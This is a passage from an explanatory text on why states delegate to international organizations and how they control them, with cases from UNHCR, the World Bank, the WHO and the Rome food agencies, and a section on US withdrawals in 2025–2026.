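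Barnett and Finnemore doubt that officials mainly want to expand their organizations, since many NATO officials opposed NATO's expansion. Like Cortell and Peterson, they instead explain what officials want by looking at their professions and the culture of their workplace.

That culture can also lead an organization to defeat its own stated purpose, which Barnett and Finnemore call a pathology. Officials may treat a familiar procedure as the goal, as in Bosnia, where they held elections that confirmed the ethnic separation they had come to prevent. They may also apply one remedy everywhere. Critics accused the IMF of doing this in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when it prescribed budget cuts for governments that had not overspent. Exceptions to a rule may also gradually become normal, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

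### How UNHCR came to accept unsafe returns

Barnett and Finnemore see this last process in the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. The central rule of refugee law, non-refoulement, forbids governments to send people back to a place where they would face persecution. Refugees can settle in the country that took them in, move to a third country or go home. Before 1980, UNHCR treated going home as only one of these options and insisted that every return be safe and voluntary.

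Over the following years it lowered this standard. In its manuals and the resolutions of its executive committee, it began to weigh the rule against other goals, such as building peace. Officials could defend each small departure in its own circumstances, but the departures added up. Because staff moved on, later decision-makers might not have known that anyone had once considered the practice dangerous. According to Barnett and Finnemore, more refugees went home against their will as a result.

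UNHCR's departments disagreed about repatriation. Lawyers in the protection division saw themselves as the refugees' advocates and insisted on their legal rights. The regional bureaus paid more attention to the causes of refugee movements and to pressure from governments, and were more willing to risk a return if it might help a peace agreement. Officials also tended to think of refugees as powerless, so they did not feel obliged to consult them about going home.

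*Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) traces this change in the case of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Burma. About 250,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 1991 and 1992. UNHCR protested when Bangladesh began forcing refugees back, but by 1994 it was promoting returns itself and had replaced individual interviews with mass registration. A 1995 survey by the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières found that most respondents did not know they could refuse to return.

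Governments had reasons to want these returns. Bangladesh did not want to keep the refugees, and UNHCR depends on voluntary contributions from governments that would rather not pay for camps indefinitely. A realist could therefore say that UNHCR gave in to pressure from states. Barnett and Finnemore accept that outside pressure matters, but pressure alone does not explain why officials came to regard a risky return as a normal way to help refugees. In 1999 they knew of no study that had looked for this process in an international organization, and they offered UNHCR only as an example that came to mind. The case makes their explanation plausible, but it cannot show how common such pathologies are.

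### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Institutionalists expect members to be better off with an organization than without it, and expect its form to suit its task. Principal-agent theory predicts more agency slack when supervision is weak. The rival accounts make different predictions, and each could be wrong.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer | Strong states act as they would have acted without the organization | A strong state accepts a costly decision on a matter vital to its security |
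| Gruber | Some members join although they would have preferred that nobody create the organization | Those members wanted it before the strong states moved ahead |
| Stone | Staff follow the rules in ordinary cases, but a strong state gets exceptions in urgent ones | A strong state's friends get the same treatment however high the stakes |
| Roger | Similar problems lead to different kinds of organization, depending on politics inside powerful states | Form follows the problem, whatever the domestic politics |
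| Barnett and Finnemore | Staff keep up practices that defeat the organization's purpose, even when no member wants them and the staff gain nothing | Such practices end once members supervise the staff more closely |

Supervision is a useful test because the theories predict different effects from it. If staff avoid work or pursue aims that members do not share, closer monitoring should help. If they follow a rule that no longer serves its purpose, more reporting and procedures could make the problem worse.

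UNHCR is a difficult case to learn from because the habits of its staff matched what many governments wanted. Researchers can learn more when the two conflict, for example when staff continue a practice that powerful members oppose. The best evidence for Stone's account comes from comparing how an organization treats the same country in a quiet year and in a crisis.

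## Does need or power better predict what states delegate?

If states delegate to solve problems, they should delegate more where cheating is tempting, information is poor or many governments have to act together. If power determines what they delegate, they should delegate less where a dominant state would lose freedom of action, and the rules they agree on should favour that state. Most researchers set out to test the first expectation, but their results also provide evidence about the second.

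### Eight case studies

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal asked specialists to test their conjectures on eight cases, in fields ranging from trade and aviation to the treatment of prisoners of war. In *Rational Design* (2001), they count nearly 70% of the findings as strongly positive and about 11% as strongly negative. Of the twelve findings on centralization, eight support a conjecture outright, one supports it weakly, and three go against it, two of them with qualifications.

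Two cases clearly supported the prediction that states centralize more when the incentive to cheat is stronger. This appears to favor need, but it is weaker evidence about delegation to international organizations because, as Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge, states did not give the central role to one in either case. Walter Mattli's case was about private companies choosing where to take their disputes to arbitration. Thomas Oatley's was about the European Payments Union, which settled trade balances among western European countries after the Second World War. The central actor there was effectively the United States, which supplied the hard currency. It obtained majority voting on the union's managing board and gained further influence by attaching conditions to its aid. The Europeans limited the board's authority, and each country kept a veto over the board's decisions in another organization.

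The contrary cases show why states may not create a central body to deal with a serious problem. James Morrow found that governments worried about the treatment of prisoners of war agreed on common rules but centralized little. Many breaches happen on the battlefield, where each government has to restrain its own soldiers. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, Red Cross delegates can visit prisoner-of-war camps, but they cannot supervise a surrender during a battle.

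In John Richards's study of postwar aviation, governments negotiated routes and passenger numbers in pairs, even though the market was very uncertain. They set fares together, but only by unanimous agreement. There was some central enforcement, since inspectors could fine airlines that broke the agreed fares. But governments kept individual control even as more countries joined, which Koremenos and colleagues attribute to aviation's importance for security and national prestige.

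The project also had only eight cases, and each author tested only the conjectures most relevant to their case. A condition could therefore be present without having the predicted effect, and the study might not record it. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, adds that "centralization" is too broad a category. It covers work done by a committee of all members, by a small group of states such as the Security Council, and by independent officials such as the European Commission's. Only the last is delegation in the narrow sense. Duffield also criticizes the project for paying little attention to power, although six of the eight cases involved conflicts over who gets what, where a strong state's resources should matter most.

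### A random sample of treaties

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) avoided concentrating on famous institutions by randomly sampling 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the treaties registered with the United Nations. One set of coders judged which problems the parties faced, such as a temptation to cheat, and a separate set recorded what each agreement provided for. This reduced the risk that coders would judge a problem severe because they knew the treaty had strong inspectors.

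The average agreement created no intergovernmental body, but states can also delegate by giving a task to an existing court or organization. An earlier analysis, *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008), found some delegation in almost half of agreements. States delegated dispute settlement most often. They were more likely to delegate to an outside body when they faced enforcement problems or uncertainty, when there were more parties, and when the parties differed more from one another. These findings all fit the conjectures.

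The 2016 sample shows how the use of three functions varies by subject:

| Function | How common provisions are | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Just over half of agreements | The parties report on themselves, an outside body checks them, or both |
| Dispute settlement | About half of agreements, but fewer than a third of environmental ones | Anyone from the parties themselves to a court whose jurisdiction they must accept |
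| Punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements, far fewer on the environment and security | Usually an existing international organization, sometimes the members |

International organizations have a formal role in monitoring 63% of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. This is evidence that need predicts delegation, because governments are tempted to keep banned weapons and can easily hide them. Koremenos concludes that uncertainty about what others are doing does not by itself require a central monitor, which corrects one of the original conjectures. A government that shares rainfall data with its neighbours gains nothing by lying, so its own reports may be enough. The case for an outside monitor is stronger when governments have a reason to cheat and cannot see one another's conduct.

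Power affects the terms of these arrangements. When some parties are much stronger than others, the rules on monitoring and punishment often treat the parties unequally, although weighted voting is uncommon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five countries it recognizes as having them. The treaty relies on inspectors because weapons programmes are hard to detect, but that difficulty does not explain why the five are exempt.

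That treaty also contains no punishment provisions, whereas the International Coffee Agreements set out punishments in great detail. Koremenos (2011) argues that states may leave such provisions out on purpose and rely on informal punishment. If so, counting formal clauses understates how much punishment states expect and may also hide the influence of power, since usually only strong states can impose serious sanctions on their own.

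The sample gives a two-page agreement on fighting locusts the same weight as the agreement that created the IMF. Koremenos argues that researchers should not decide in advance which agreements matter, because a modest one between two poor countries might improve many lives. But equal weighting means the results show which functions states delegate most often, not where they delegate the most authority. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) point out in *Design in Context* that tests of this kind also leave out whether the parties already have agreements with one another. Two governments whose earlier treaty worked well may feel less need for a court in the next one, even if the problem is the same.

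Jessica Green and Jeff Colgan's *Protecting Sovereignty, Protecting the Planet* (2013) compares the functions that states delegate in environmental treaties. It distinguishes tasks such as monitoring, implementation and rule-making, and records whether states gave them to international organizations or to private actors. States were consistently more willing to delegate some functions than others, which Green and Colgan attribute partly to how much sovereignty states would give up. States can also delegate to bodies whose members include private groups, as they did when they gave the secretariat's work for the 1971 Ramsar Convention on wetlands to the International Union for Conservation of Nature. But environmental treaties rarely threaten a state's survival, so states may be less willing to delegate functions that involve weapons.

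### Seventy-two organizations

A treaty can delegate a task to an organization without showing how much power its staff have. Hooghe and Marks measured this in organizations that generally had at least 50 permanent staff, a written constitution and a decision-making body that met every year. They scored delegation by whether the secretariat could initiate action on nine matters, such as drafting the budget or proposing to suspend a member. They scored pooling by whether governments had given up their vetoes in six kinds of decision, whether those decisions were binding and whether they needed ratification.

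The Universal Postal Union and the Economic Community of West African States illustrate the finding that members of broader organizations delegate more but pool less. The Universal Postal Union covers a single policy. Its secretariat can make proposals only on the budget, but its member governments decide both policy and the budget by simple majority. The Economic Community of West African States covers about 20 policies. Only its commission can propose policy, and the commission also drafts the budget and makes proposals about members that break the rules, but the governments decide everything by consensus.

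Membership had an even larger effect on pooling. An organization of three to six states typically requires unanimity for every decision, while a global one does not require it for at least two or three of the six kinds of decision. The argument from need predicts this, because the more states hold a veto, the more likely one of them is to block a decision.

The evidence on power is less robust. Organizations whose strongest member was far more powerful than the average one delegated less to their staff. A dominant state may have resisted delegation because it had the most freedom to lose, or smaller members may have feared that it would control the secretariat. But the effect of power disappeared when Hooghe and Marks used figures from each organization's founding, or from 1950 if that was later, while the effects of membership and breadth remained. Power also had no clear effect on pooling.

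This does not show that power is unimportant. The sample leaves out informal forums, and Roger found that politics inside powerful states helps decide whether governments create a formal organization. The data therefore omit any organization that a powerful state prevented from being founded. The formal scores also miss the kind of informal influence that Stone found in the IMF. Even with power and the other factors included, the model explains only about a quarter of the variation in delegation, compared with about two-thirds of the variation in pooling.

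The type of problem may explain some of the rest. The organization for international rail transport has more majority voting than its size and breadth would predict. Its members mostly coordinate technical standards, so they lose much more by failing to agree than by being outvoted.

*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scored the authority of 76 organizations for each year from 1950 to 2010. *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations* (Lenz, 2018) reports that about four in five changed how much they delegated, pooled or both, so the problems that founders faced cannot fully explain an organization's present authority. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) argues that shared problems push states towards more cooperation, but that people's wish to govern themselves holds states back, especially where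 people feel little community across borders.

Members of informal bodies also sometimes delegate more over time. *Informal organizations over time* (2024; journal issue June 2026) examines why.

### Designs that come from other organizations

The studies so far mostly treat an organization's design as the choice of governments, although officials of existing organizations often help design new ones. Tana Johnson argues in *Organizational Progeny* (2014) that these officials try to protect the new organization from government interference, and she finds that organizations designed with their help tended to give states fewer means of control. A secretariat's independence may therefore reflect what these officials wanted as well as what governments thought the task required.

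Governments can press for control over a new international body. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, after the United States had pushed for a body of governments instead of one made up only of independent scientists. Scientists write the panel's reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The need for shared research explains why such a panel is useful, but bargaining among officials and governments explains much about who controls its conclusions.

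States also copy existing treaties and institutions. Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) compares several hundred trade agreements and finds that at least 100 took 80% or more of their content from a single earlier treaty. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse (2012) found that regional organizations elsewhere had adopted features of the European Union, though to very different degrees.

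A copied institution may not work like the original. The Andean Community modelled its court on the European Court of Justice, but Karen Alter and Laurence Helfer (2010) found that Andean judges had been much less willing to expand the law. The European judges had more support from national courts and lawyers, and governments could not reproduce that support by copying a treaty.

Copying can still be a sensible response to need. Koremenos and colleagues count it as rational design when states borrow a design that works in similar conditions, since creating a new one would waste time. Copying counts against a functional explanation only when states borrow a design that does not suit their problem, or keep it after it has failed. Koremenos replies to Börzel and Risse that much of their evidence concerns countries joining the EU, which deliberately spreads its own rules, whereas the agreements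 in the random sample arose more independently. This reply is fair for many treaties but less convincing for trade, given Allee and Elsig's results. If 20 agreements share a dispute clause because their drafters used the same template, they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence that the problem required it.

### Can design reveal purpose?

Almost any institution is useful to someone, so a researcher who starts from its design can usually find a problem it solves. Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, argues that the rational design project did not address rival explanations. For instance, states might choose a design because they think it is proper, not because they have calculated its benefits. Even if they do calculate, a deeper explanation would have to account for where their goals came from.

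One of the project's own examples fits both explanations. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place to negotiate stronger patent rules, but the countries that produced most patents moved the issue to the WTO. Koremenos and colleagues attribute the move to the WTO's better means of enforcement. But a country that had to buy patented medicines might have preferred weak enforcement. The move served the needs of the countries strong enough to bring it about, so it does not show whether need or power better predicts delegation.

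Koremenos and colleagues reply that they did not fit the conjectures to the results, because they wrote them before the case studies began. They later dropped two, one with weak support and one with strong support. Some of the others failed, including the conjecture that states restrict membership when cheating is a serious problem, which was contradicted by all three cases that tested it. Wendt also suggested that states might prefer rigid rules in areas such as human rights, where they do what seems right. In a sample of 149 agreements, 24% of those on human rights had escape clauses, compared with 5.4% of economic ones.

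These replies answer the charge that the theory can explain any design, because some of its predictions turned out to be wrong, but they do not rule out rival explanations for the predictions that succeeded. Koremenos and colleagues chose not to test their conjectures against other theories, arguing that each theory might explain a different part of the same institution. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it leaves open how far need explains the predictions' success. Records of negotiations would help, particularly if they showed governments rejecting a design because it would not solve the problem, or accepting one they disliked because a stronger state insisted.

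Other scholars had observed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suspected that many treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. Suppose a country is already going to cut its emissions by 10% because it is replacing old power stations. It will comply perfectly with a treaty that requires a 10% cut, but the treaty will have changed nothing. A treaty that required a 40% cut would create a much stronger temptation to cheat, and would probably need enforcement.

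The same kind of selection can mislead a study of delegation. Suppose 100 groups of governments each face a problem they can solve only with inspectors. Sixty groups accept inspectors and sign a treaty. The other 40 refuse, and their talks collapse. A researcher who looks only at signed treaties will find inspectors in all 60 and may conclude that need always leads to delegation, when it did in only 60% of cases. If the other talks failed because a powerful state refused inspectors, the researcher will also miss the influence of power.

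Koremenos answers that states would not bargain so hard over the details of treaties that made no difference. This is suggestive, but governments may also bargain hard to keep a treaty from constraining them. A better reply is that Downs and his co-authors themselves expect more demanding agreements to need stronger enforcement, which is close to what the rational design theory predicts. Their argument therefore weakens claims that treaties change behaviour more than it weakens claims about how states design them. Koremenos also examines the selection problem directly, using decades of failed cooperation between the United States and Cuba as one example. But a sample of treaties in force can show only what states include when they reach agreement, not how often they fail to agree because one of them refuses to delegate.

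### What states delegate and what they keep

States often delegate dispute settlement, the preparation of decisions and, where cheating is both tempting and hard to detect, monitoring. It is surprising that they delegate dispute settlement so often, because a binding ruling can restrict a state's freedom more than a report does. Governments may accept these procedures partly because they expect to use them only occasionally. In the 2016 sample, 80% of agreements with formal procedures also encouraged the parties to settle informally, so a government can accept a court and still hope to avoid using it.

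States rarely let an organization's staff make the final decision. Hooghe and Marks examined 72 organizations and found none in which the secretariat had the last word on policy, the budget, appointments, or the admission or suspension of members. Security and environmental agreements also rarely provide for formal punishment. Those that do usually rely on an existing organization, which governments may control.

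Need is the best-supported explanation of which tasks states delegate and why some agreements delegate more than others. It predicts the use of outside monitors in disarmament, the spread of majority voting in large organizations and the work that broad organizations give their staff. Power better explains who escapes inspection, who keeps a veto and whether governments create a formal organization at all. Its total influence is harder to measure because the agreements that strong states block are missing from the data. Imitation explains much of the wording of trade agreements and some of the structure of regional organizations, but there is less evidence that it determines how much authority governments give up.

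## Can states control the organizations they create, and does independence help?

Governments usually make the final decisions on policy and budgets, but a secretariat may still not do what they want from day to day. Scholars have debated this most closely in the case of the World Bank's treatment of the environment.

### How green did the World Bank become?

In the 1980s the World Bank helped pay for a highway through the Amazon in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. Settlers poured in along the road, cleared large areas of forest and brought diseases that killed indigenous people. Environmental groups complained to the US Congress, which had to approve American money for the Bank's loans to the poorest countries.

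Congress has only indirect control over a World Bank loan officer in Brazil. It can instruct the US Treasury, which instructs the American director on the Bank's board, who is only one of the directors supervising the management. But Congress could threaten to withhold money, and it could attach conditions to the money it provided. A 1989 law barred the American director from supporting projects with serious environmental effects unless the Bank had first released an assessment of those effects. In 1993, again under pressure from Congress, the Bank created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people whom its projects had harmed.

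Nielson and Tierney's *Delegation to International Organizations* (2003) used these reforms to test whether states can control a secretariat. They sorted the Bank's loans from 1980 to 2000 into five types: traditional projects such as dams and roads, agriculture, finance, social projects and the environment. Traditional projects made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980, but by 1998 social and environmental projects had become the most common types, a shift Nielson compared to turning an ocean liner. Lending changed most clearly after 1985 and 1992, when congressional leaders threatened to withdraw funding, according to BYU News's *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*.

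The timing is consistent with the Bank responding to its largest shareholder, but it doesn't rule out other causes. In the same years, protest groups were also pressing the Bank directly, and many governments and development economists were changing their minds about the environment.

In a 2005 reply, the political scientist Tamar Gutner agreed that principal-agent theory was the most promising approach to international organizations, but questioned Nielson and Tierney's methods and data. In related work she argued that the Bank's performance lagged well behind its environmental mandate, partly because states had given it conflicting tasks. Donors wanted the Bank to protect forests, while borrowing governments, which are also members, wanted roads and power stations. A new policy leaves that conflict for staff to handle, and they still have to get loans approved.

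The amount of environmental spending researchers record depends on how they classify loans. A $100 million irrigation loan might include $10 million to restore a wetland. If researchers file the whole loan under agriculture, they record no environmental spending. If the Bank then removes the restoration from that loan and finances it separately, they will record an increase of $10 million, although the Bank is funding the same work.

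Nielson and Tierney (2005), in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, defended their contribution and proposed ways to answer the questions Gutner had raised. Tierney later helped collect data that avoid much of the classification problem. Powers, Roberts and Tierney (2009), in *Greenwashing or Mainstreaming?*, used the budgets of individual projects from 1994 to 2007 to measure how much money was for environmental purposes. They found no increase in environmental funding within the Bank's ordinary projects, even after it approved its first official environment strategy in 2001, although its general statements about the environment had multiplied. In what the Bank wrote about particular operations, however, more discussion of the environment did go with more spending.

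These results weaken the original finding but don't overturn it. Most of the change that Nielson and Tierney saw could have happened before 1994, and a bank can make more environmental loans without changing its road projects. But the later data support Gutner's main point, that members can get a new policy adopted more easily than they can change what staff do in hundreds of projects.

The gap seems to have lasted. *Towards a green, clean, resilient world?* (Nägele and Thiemann, 2025) describes the Bank's environmental agenda as organizational hypocrisy. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that infrastructure and agriculture, where a focus on climate should show up most, stayed at about 40 to 50% of the Bank's lending between the 2015 and 2024 financial years. It noted that the Bank's main lending arm still lends largely according to what its clients ask for. If so, the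 Bank is not simply escaping its members' control, because the clients are members too.

### Two attempts to regain control

The European Commission surprised governments more suddenly during the Greek debt crisis. In May and June 2015 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, discussed a short-term loan with the Greek prime minister. The money would have come from a fund that the Commission managed for all EU members, and euro-area governments opposed using it. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, complained that the Commission had exceeded its mandate, and the Netherlands and Finland supported him. Schäuble proposed transferring some of the Commission's powers to an independent body.

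Governments were in a good position to stop Juncker. Their finance ministers met regularly, received the Commission's reports on each review of the Greek programme and decided whether to continue the assistance. The officials handling Greece reported to one department in Brussels, so there was little doubt about who was responsible. Yet in July governments themselves approved a €7.2 billion bridging loan to Greece from the same fund, with guarantees for countries outside the euro. They had regained control of the decision, but the result was close to what Juncker had wanted.

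Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) found it much harder to control their organization. In the 1980s its secretariat promoted health programmes that tied medicine to wider social development. Many developing countries liked this, but the United States thought the WHO was exceeding its mandate and wasting money. Donors restricted the regular budget, which members fund through compulsory dues, and gave more through voluntary contributions for programmes they chose themselves. The voluntary share of funding rose from 40% in 1980 to more than 70% by 2011.

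States found money easier to control than people. The WHO has six regional offices, and governments in each region choose the regional director, so members as a whole could not credibly threaten to dismiss one. The headquarters in Geneva had little information about how the regional and country offices spent their money. An external auditor resigned after the African office refused to give her information she had requested. UN inspectors examined the WHO several times, but its secretariat agreed to carry out only about a third of their recommendations. Members responded by adding more auditors and committees, most of which again focused mainly on Geneva.

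Budget cuts give a government less control over an organization that has another source of income. Cuts shrank the WHO only temporarily. Its permanent staff fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998, then grew to more than 6,200 by 2014. By then the Gates Foundation was giving it $256 million a year, compared with $300 million from the United States.

The two cases suggest that threats work best when an organization depends on its members for money and when members know which officials to hold responsible. But the cases differ in many other ways. Eurozone ministers were dealing with one loan over a few weeks, while WHO members were trying to reform a worldwide bureaucracy over decades.

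Voluntary funding also changed who controlled the WHO. Members set the regular budget together, as a collective principal, but each donor decides alone what its voluntary contribution is for. The United States could therefore get more of what it wanted from the WHO without persuading the other members. The WHO's staff ended up answering to many separate donors, but the membership as a whole did not regain control.

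### Why failures get more attention

The best-known recent example of a secretariat acting without permission also comes from the WHO. In the spring of 2003, during the outbreak of the lung disease SARS, it advised travellers to avoid places including Hong Kong and Toronto. No treaty gave it clear authority to do this, and Canada protested. But rather than take the power away, governments adopted new health regulations in 2005 that let the WHO act on reports from unofficial sources and declare international emergencies.

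The warnings are hard to call agency slack if most members approved of them afterwards. Cortell and Peterson use the episode in a study of the WHO and the WTO, and conclude that even agents capable of slack usually act as their principals intend.

Published research makes disobedience look more common than it is, because scholars rarely write about secretariats that carry out routine work as instructed. If staff disobey in 5 cases out of 100, and scholars study those 5 along with 5 ordinary ones, half of the published cases will involve disobedience. The cases above can therefore show how control breaks down and how governments respond, but not how often control breaks down.

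Heldt et al. examined 16 UN institutions that were not chosen for their scandals. They found two combinations of conditions that led to slack, but no single weakness that was enough on its own. Both combinations included staffing rules that favour the secretariat, along with either wide staff access to third parties, such as private groups, or extensive authority and a vague mandate.

Tighter control also affects secretariats differently. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, point out that control can reduce staff discretion but does not determine how hard staff will try to get around it. If governments impose the same reporting rule on two organizations, one may comply while the other evades it.

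### Independence on paper and in practice

Control is worth having only if it makes an organization more useful. If the argument for neutral bodies is right, governments can damage an organization by interfering too much. Testing this requires a way to measure how independent organizations are.

*The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson 2006) scores regional economic organizations on how far their design frees them from individual member states. The scores depend on how members take decisions, what the secretariat may do and how the organization settles disputes. For example, an organization scores higher if members can outvote one another than if each has a veto. The scores make it possible to compare organizations whose treaties look very different, but like Hooghe and Marks's scores, they measure formal rules and not what happens in practice.

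Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, measured independence both in practice and on paper. For independence in practice, he surveyed the heads of 53 organizations, asking whether their staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the agenda, and whether governments normally decided by majority vote or by consensus. He added two figures from the accounts: the share of contributions that came from sources other than states, and the share of income that the organization earned itself. For independence on paper, he scored the same six items from the formal rules.

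The two scores correlated at only 0.35. They differed after rounding in almost four-fifths of the organizations, and in about 40% of those cases the gap was at least two points on a six-point scale.

Lall measured performance using assessments by five donor governments: Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. The British and Australian assessments, which covered the most organizations, rated whether an organization achieved its goals, used money well and was accountable. Both governments consulted charities, businesses and other governments, and checked opinions against other data. The five sets of ratings agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.49.

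Lall compared organizations after allowing for their age, number of staff and whether they had field offices. He ran the comparison six times, once with each government's ratings and once with the average of all five. Organizations with more independence in practice performed better in five of the six comparisons, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. Independence on paper had no statistically clear relationship with performance in any of them.

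Lall argues that governments are a more serious problem for international organizations than staff are, because governments create an organization for a common purpose and are later tempted to use it for national ones. Staff have less reason to undermine the organization, since a successful one attracts more money and influence, and many of them believe in its work. This reverses the usual concern in principal-agent theory, which is that staff will pursue their own aims.

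Formal rules cannot solve this problem, because nobody can make governments obey them. Lall argues that organizations are protected instead by technical work that governments find hard to second-guess, and by alliances with charities, companies and other international organizations that share the secretariat's goals and have the money or political contacts to defend it. Alliances in name only offer no protection. Both technical work and active alliances were associated with more independence in practice.

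### Two food agencies in Rome

Lall illustrates the argument with the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Both are based in Rome, have nearly universal membership and give their secretariats a large role under their rules. Each had about 4,000 staff at the time. The WFP had the eighth-highest average rating among 50 organizations in the British and Australian assessments, and the FAO had the fifth-lowest.

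At the FAO, committees of government delegates propose the main programmes, although its constitution gives that job to the director-general. Governments decide almost everything by consensus, even though the rules call for a vote. The major food exporters blocked a plan for a world food reserve in 1946 because it might lower prices, and in 1954 they secured rules to stop food aid from displacing their commercial exports. When developing countries later gained more influence and asked for larger programmes, rich countries delayed or withheld contributions and sometimes threatened to leave.

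World Food Programme (WFP) staff write their own plans and budget, and governments mostly approve them. During the Cold War, staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. The United States usually let these projects pass because it expected to lose a vote. The WFP also works with about 1,250 charities and other private groups, some of which have political influence in their home countries. American farm and shipping interests preferred the WFP to hand out American food, but CARE and Save the Children helped persuade the United States to accept the WFP buying more food near where it was needed.

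This is a persuasive account of how alliances can work, but the comparison unfairly favors the WFP. The WFP delivers food to almost 100 million people a year, which donors can count. Much of the FAO's work is statistics, advice and standards, whose benefits are harder to trace. Administration also naturally takes a larger share of the budget at a body that mainly employs experts than at one that buys and ships food. And the FAO has had successes, such as helping to eradicate the cattle disease rinderpest, which the world's animal health authorities declared gone in 2011.

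The United States may also have had less need to supervise the WFP because every executive director appointed from 1992 to 2023 was American. The WFP's apparent independence may therefore partly reflect careful selection of its directors.

Lall acknowledges that causation could also run the other way, with governments giving successful organizations more freedom. His interviews suggest that this happened at the WFP, and that the FAO's poor results made governments trust it less. He tried to isolate the effect of independence by using technical complexity as a substitute for it, assuming that complex work does not itself improve ratings. The results held up, but he cautions that nobody can verify that assumption.

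Most of the 53 organizations work on aid, health, education or the environment, so the sample offers little evidence about inspectors or courts. The score for independence on paper is also cruder than the score for independence in practice, because it records only whether the rules allow outside income, not how much. This could weaken its link with performance. The safest conclusion is that formal guarantees of independence are a poor guide to how freely an organization works, and that in development work, freer organizations tend to perform better.

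Heldt et al. found that access to third parties can contribute to slack. That finding and Lall's can both be right, because Lall measures whether an organization achieves its stated goals, not whether it does what member states want. If a charity helps a secretariat resist governments that are trying to protect their farmers, the alliance can produce both slack and better results.

### Leaving and cutting off the money

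When other means of control fail, a government can stop paying or leave. In a 2019 study of 493 organizations since 1945, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found only about 200 withdrawals and little evidence that nationalism was the main cause. States were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members and when others had already left. A state's importance in the organization also mattered. In later work they argue that states often use exit, or the threat of it, to bargain for changes.

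A threat to leave an organization gives its staff and other members a reason to compromise, but a government that leaves loses its vote. US withdrawals and funding cuts since January 2025 are an unusually large test of both tactics.

| Body | What the United States did | What happened to the body |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Ordered withdrawal on 20 January 2025, with effect from 22 January 2026 | Cut its planned 2026–27 budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose almost a quarter of its staff |
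| UNESCO | Announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026 | Said that the United States supplied about 8% of its budget and that it was not planning layoffs |
| UN climate secretariat | Stopped paying in 2025, then announced in January 2026 that it would leave the underlying treaty | Bloomberg Philanthropies offered to cover the missing American dues |
| WFP | Remained a donor but cut its aid sharply in 2025 | Projected that its funding would fall from almost $10 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion, and planned to cut up to 30% of its jobs |

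In its executive order on leaving the WHO, the American government criticized the organization's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of American dues. It also complained that the WHO had not shown independence from its members' political influence. The government therefore objected to the influence of other states as well as to its own lack of control. Argentina announced its withdrawal two weeks later. The United States treated its exit as complete in January 2026 without paying its 2024 and 2025 dues, although it had promised on joining to settle its obligations for the current year before leaving.

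In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20% and adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics. This fits Epstein and O'Halloran's prediction that the other members may cooperate more deeply once a reluctant one has gone. The WHO's members were still careful about sovereignty. The treaty states that it gives the secretariat no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, and it left for further negotiation the difficult question of how countries would share dangerous viruses and the resulting vaccines.

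UNESCO shows how much an organization can gain by preparing for a large member to leave, because it had found other donors since the American withdrawal of 1984. The WFP had remained dependent on American money. The United States supplied nearly half of its funding in 2024, and the charities that had helped to defend its policies could not replace that money. Lall's figures contained a hint of this weakness, since only 15% of the WFP's contributions over the previous decade came from sources other than states, barely more than the FAO's 12%. An organization that is free to decide how to spend its money can still have no protection against a donor giving less.

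In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organizations, ended participation in the UN Human Rights Council and barred funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. On 7 January 2026 he directed the government to leave 66 bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Thirty-one of the 66 were part of the UN, and for these the order defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed.

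The government also used money to keep influence in the organizations it did not leave. In December 2025 it promised $2 billion for UN humanitarian work, far less than it had given in earlier years, and limited the money to a list of countries that excluded Afghanistan and Yemen.

The bodies the United States left on the January list mostly do research or hold discussions, and it stayed in some that have authority over matters it cares about. Theories of delegation would suggest that a state leaves the bodies with the highest sovereignty costs first. The United States remained in the IMF and the World Bank, where it has the largest vote, and in the organizations that set standards for aviation, shipping and telecommunications. It also remained in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors enter other countries' nuclear sites.

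## What states delegate when military secrets are at stake

The United States has a reason to stay in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the agency's strictest inspections take place in other countries. At home, the American government lets inspectors visit civilian sites but excludes anything it considers important to national security. Few governments have let an outside body inspect their own armed forces, although the argument from need predicts a strong demand for inspectors there. An inspector who can find a hidden weapon may also see things that would help an enemy.

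### International ownership of the atom

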